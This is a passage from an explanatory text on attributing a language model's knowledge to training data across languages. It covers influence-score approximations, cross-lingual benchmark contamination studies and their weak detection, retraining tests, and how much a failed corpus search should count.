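| Direct alignment only | 48.8% / 44.5% | 45.0% / 68.9% | 50.6% / 83.0% |
| Both terms | 62.5% / 60.0% | 52.5% / 74.5% | 62.5% / 93.0% |

Adding the second term improved accuracy in all six cases. The two terms together beat every other method in five, but HyperINF did better on MMLU with the smallest model. In a related test that used each English problem to retrieve one translated example from a shared pool, adding the second term improved accuracy for two Llama models but slightly lowered it for two Qwen models.

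Finding the right translation is far easier in a pool made only of translations than in a web corpus. If one unrelated passage in 100,000 scored higher than the right translation, a pool of 200 would almost never contain such a passage, but a corpus of 365 million would contain about 3,650. The pool also has no near misses, such as a Korean article about the same potter that doesn't mention her birthplace.

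Shared tokens may also explain part of the result. Ren and colleagues found little overlap between the tokens the models predicted for an English problem and those they predicted for its translations. But the numbers in a mathematics problem usually stay the same in translation, and any token that both contexts contain raises $\kappa$. The comparison did not include a BM25 baseline, which would have shown how well digits alone can match a problem to its translations.

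The experiment also did not establish that any of the translations had been in the models' training data. It therefore tests whether a score can match texts with the same content, not whether it can find the text a model learned something from. The three models also come from different families, so the results don't clearly show the effect of size.

Ren and colleagues compared the approximation with exact gradient products on models that had not yet trained on the new data. The approximation usually got the size of the effect about right but often got the sign wrong. About 100 training steps on similar data largely fixed this. Without those steps, someone who scores the Korean sentence on the finished model could mistake a helpful passage for a harmful one.

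### Testing the best candidate

The sixth step is to calculate the Korean sentence's tail-patch score for "Gangneung", which takes seconds on suitable hardware. Training on any Korean sentence about Gangneung could make the city's name more probable, so the investigator should repeat the test with a different potter's name in the sentence. The difference between the two scores shows how much the link between this potter and the city matters.

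Experiments on benchmark contamination show that training on translated text can change English answers. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two models heavily on translated test questions, then tested them on the English originals. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Training on test questions in | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | MathQA |
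|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 60.8% | 42.0% |
| English | 98.0% | 91.6% | 97.8% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 73.3% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 71.1% | 56.2% | 86.6% |
| Korean | 68.1% | 46.2% | 81.7% |

Yao and colleagues describe the improvement on MMLU as a consistent 5% to 10%, but across both models and all seven languages it ranged from 1.4 to 17.4 points. European languages generally helped more than Asian ones. Scores fell on ARC-Challenge, a science test, possibly because the translations, which the Llama model itself produced, were poor.

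Contamination from translated questions was hard to detect. One test checks whether a model can reproduce a question's answer options. On MMLU, the Llama model trained on the English questions scored 73.3% on this test, the original model 10.0% and the model trained on the questions in Korean 4.8%. Another test flagged one of the 42 models trained on translations, fewer than the two expected by chance.

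Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, found a similar pattern in four smaller or older models that they fine-tuned on Arabic translations. English MMLU accuracy rose in all four, from 57.7% to 69.0% in Mistral and from 55.3% to 58.1% in Qwen3. A detector based on unusually confident predictions did no better than chance on MMLU. But the results were mixed on a reading test that supplies the relevant passage.

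Both studies are weaker evidence about recalling a name. The answer to an MMLU question is a letter from A to D in every language, so the model never has to turn "강릉" into "Gangneung". The comparison models also had no extra training on other questions in the foreign language, so some of the gain could come from practice with the format, though that is unlikely to explain all of the rise from 42% to 82% on MathQA.

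Rewording within English has a similar effect. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, and the model's accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Training on the passages with the most similar embeddings, none of which were duplicates, barely changed accuracy. So a high similarity score is a poor substitute for checking what a passage says.

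Retraining the model without the passage is the strongest test, because it compares two training histories, but it also takes the most computation. The investigator would have to remove every Korean text about the potter, because a model can combine facts from separate sentences. If the developers saved the model shortly before training on the Korean sentence, they can use less computation by continuing from that point twice, once with the sentence and once without it. Omitting one sentence could affect recall of the potter more than recall of a famous fact, which the model learns from many texts.

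### What a failed search shows

If no English passage matches the query's words, the fact may still be in the corpus in another language or wording. The failure therefore does not show that the model inferred the fact, or that nobody stated it. How much a failure should change the investigator's mind depends on the search's recall $r$, the chance that it would find a statement if there were one. If $\pi$ is the probability, before the search, that the corpus states the fact, the probability after finding nothing is

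$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)}$$

For example, suppose that $\pi$ is 50%, the embedding search finds a Korean statement 80% of the time and the judge accepts it 85% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, $r$ is 68%, and a failed search lowers the probability that there is a Korean statement to 24%. An English word search has a recall close to zero for Korean statements, so if it fails, the probability stays at about 50%.

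To estimate the search's recall, the investigator can choose 100 Korean passages at random, turn one fact from each into an English question, and run the same search on each question. This is better than relying on published scores, which come from much smaller collections.

Finding the Korean sentence also doesn't show that the model learned the fact from it. The model may have guessed "Gangneung" from the potter's name, or worked it out from an English article about the city's kilns. A quick check is to ask about several invented potters with Korean names. If the model answers "Gangneung" for them too, it is probably guessing. A guess or an inference is a serious possibility, because the Persian study by Oji and colleagues found little sign of transfer for subjects that the other language rarely mentioned.
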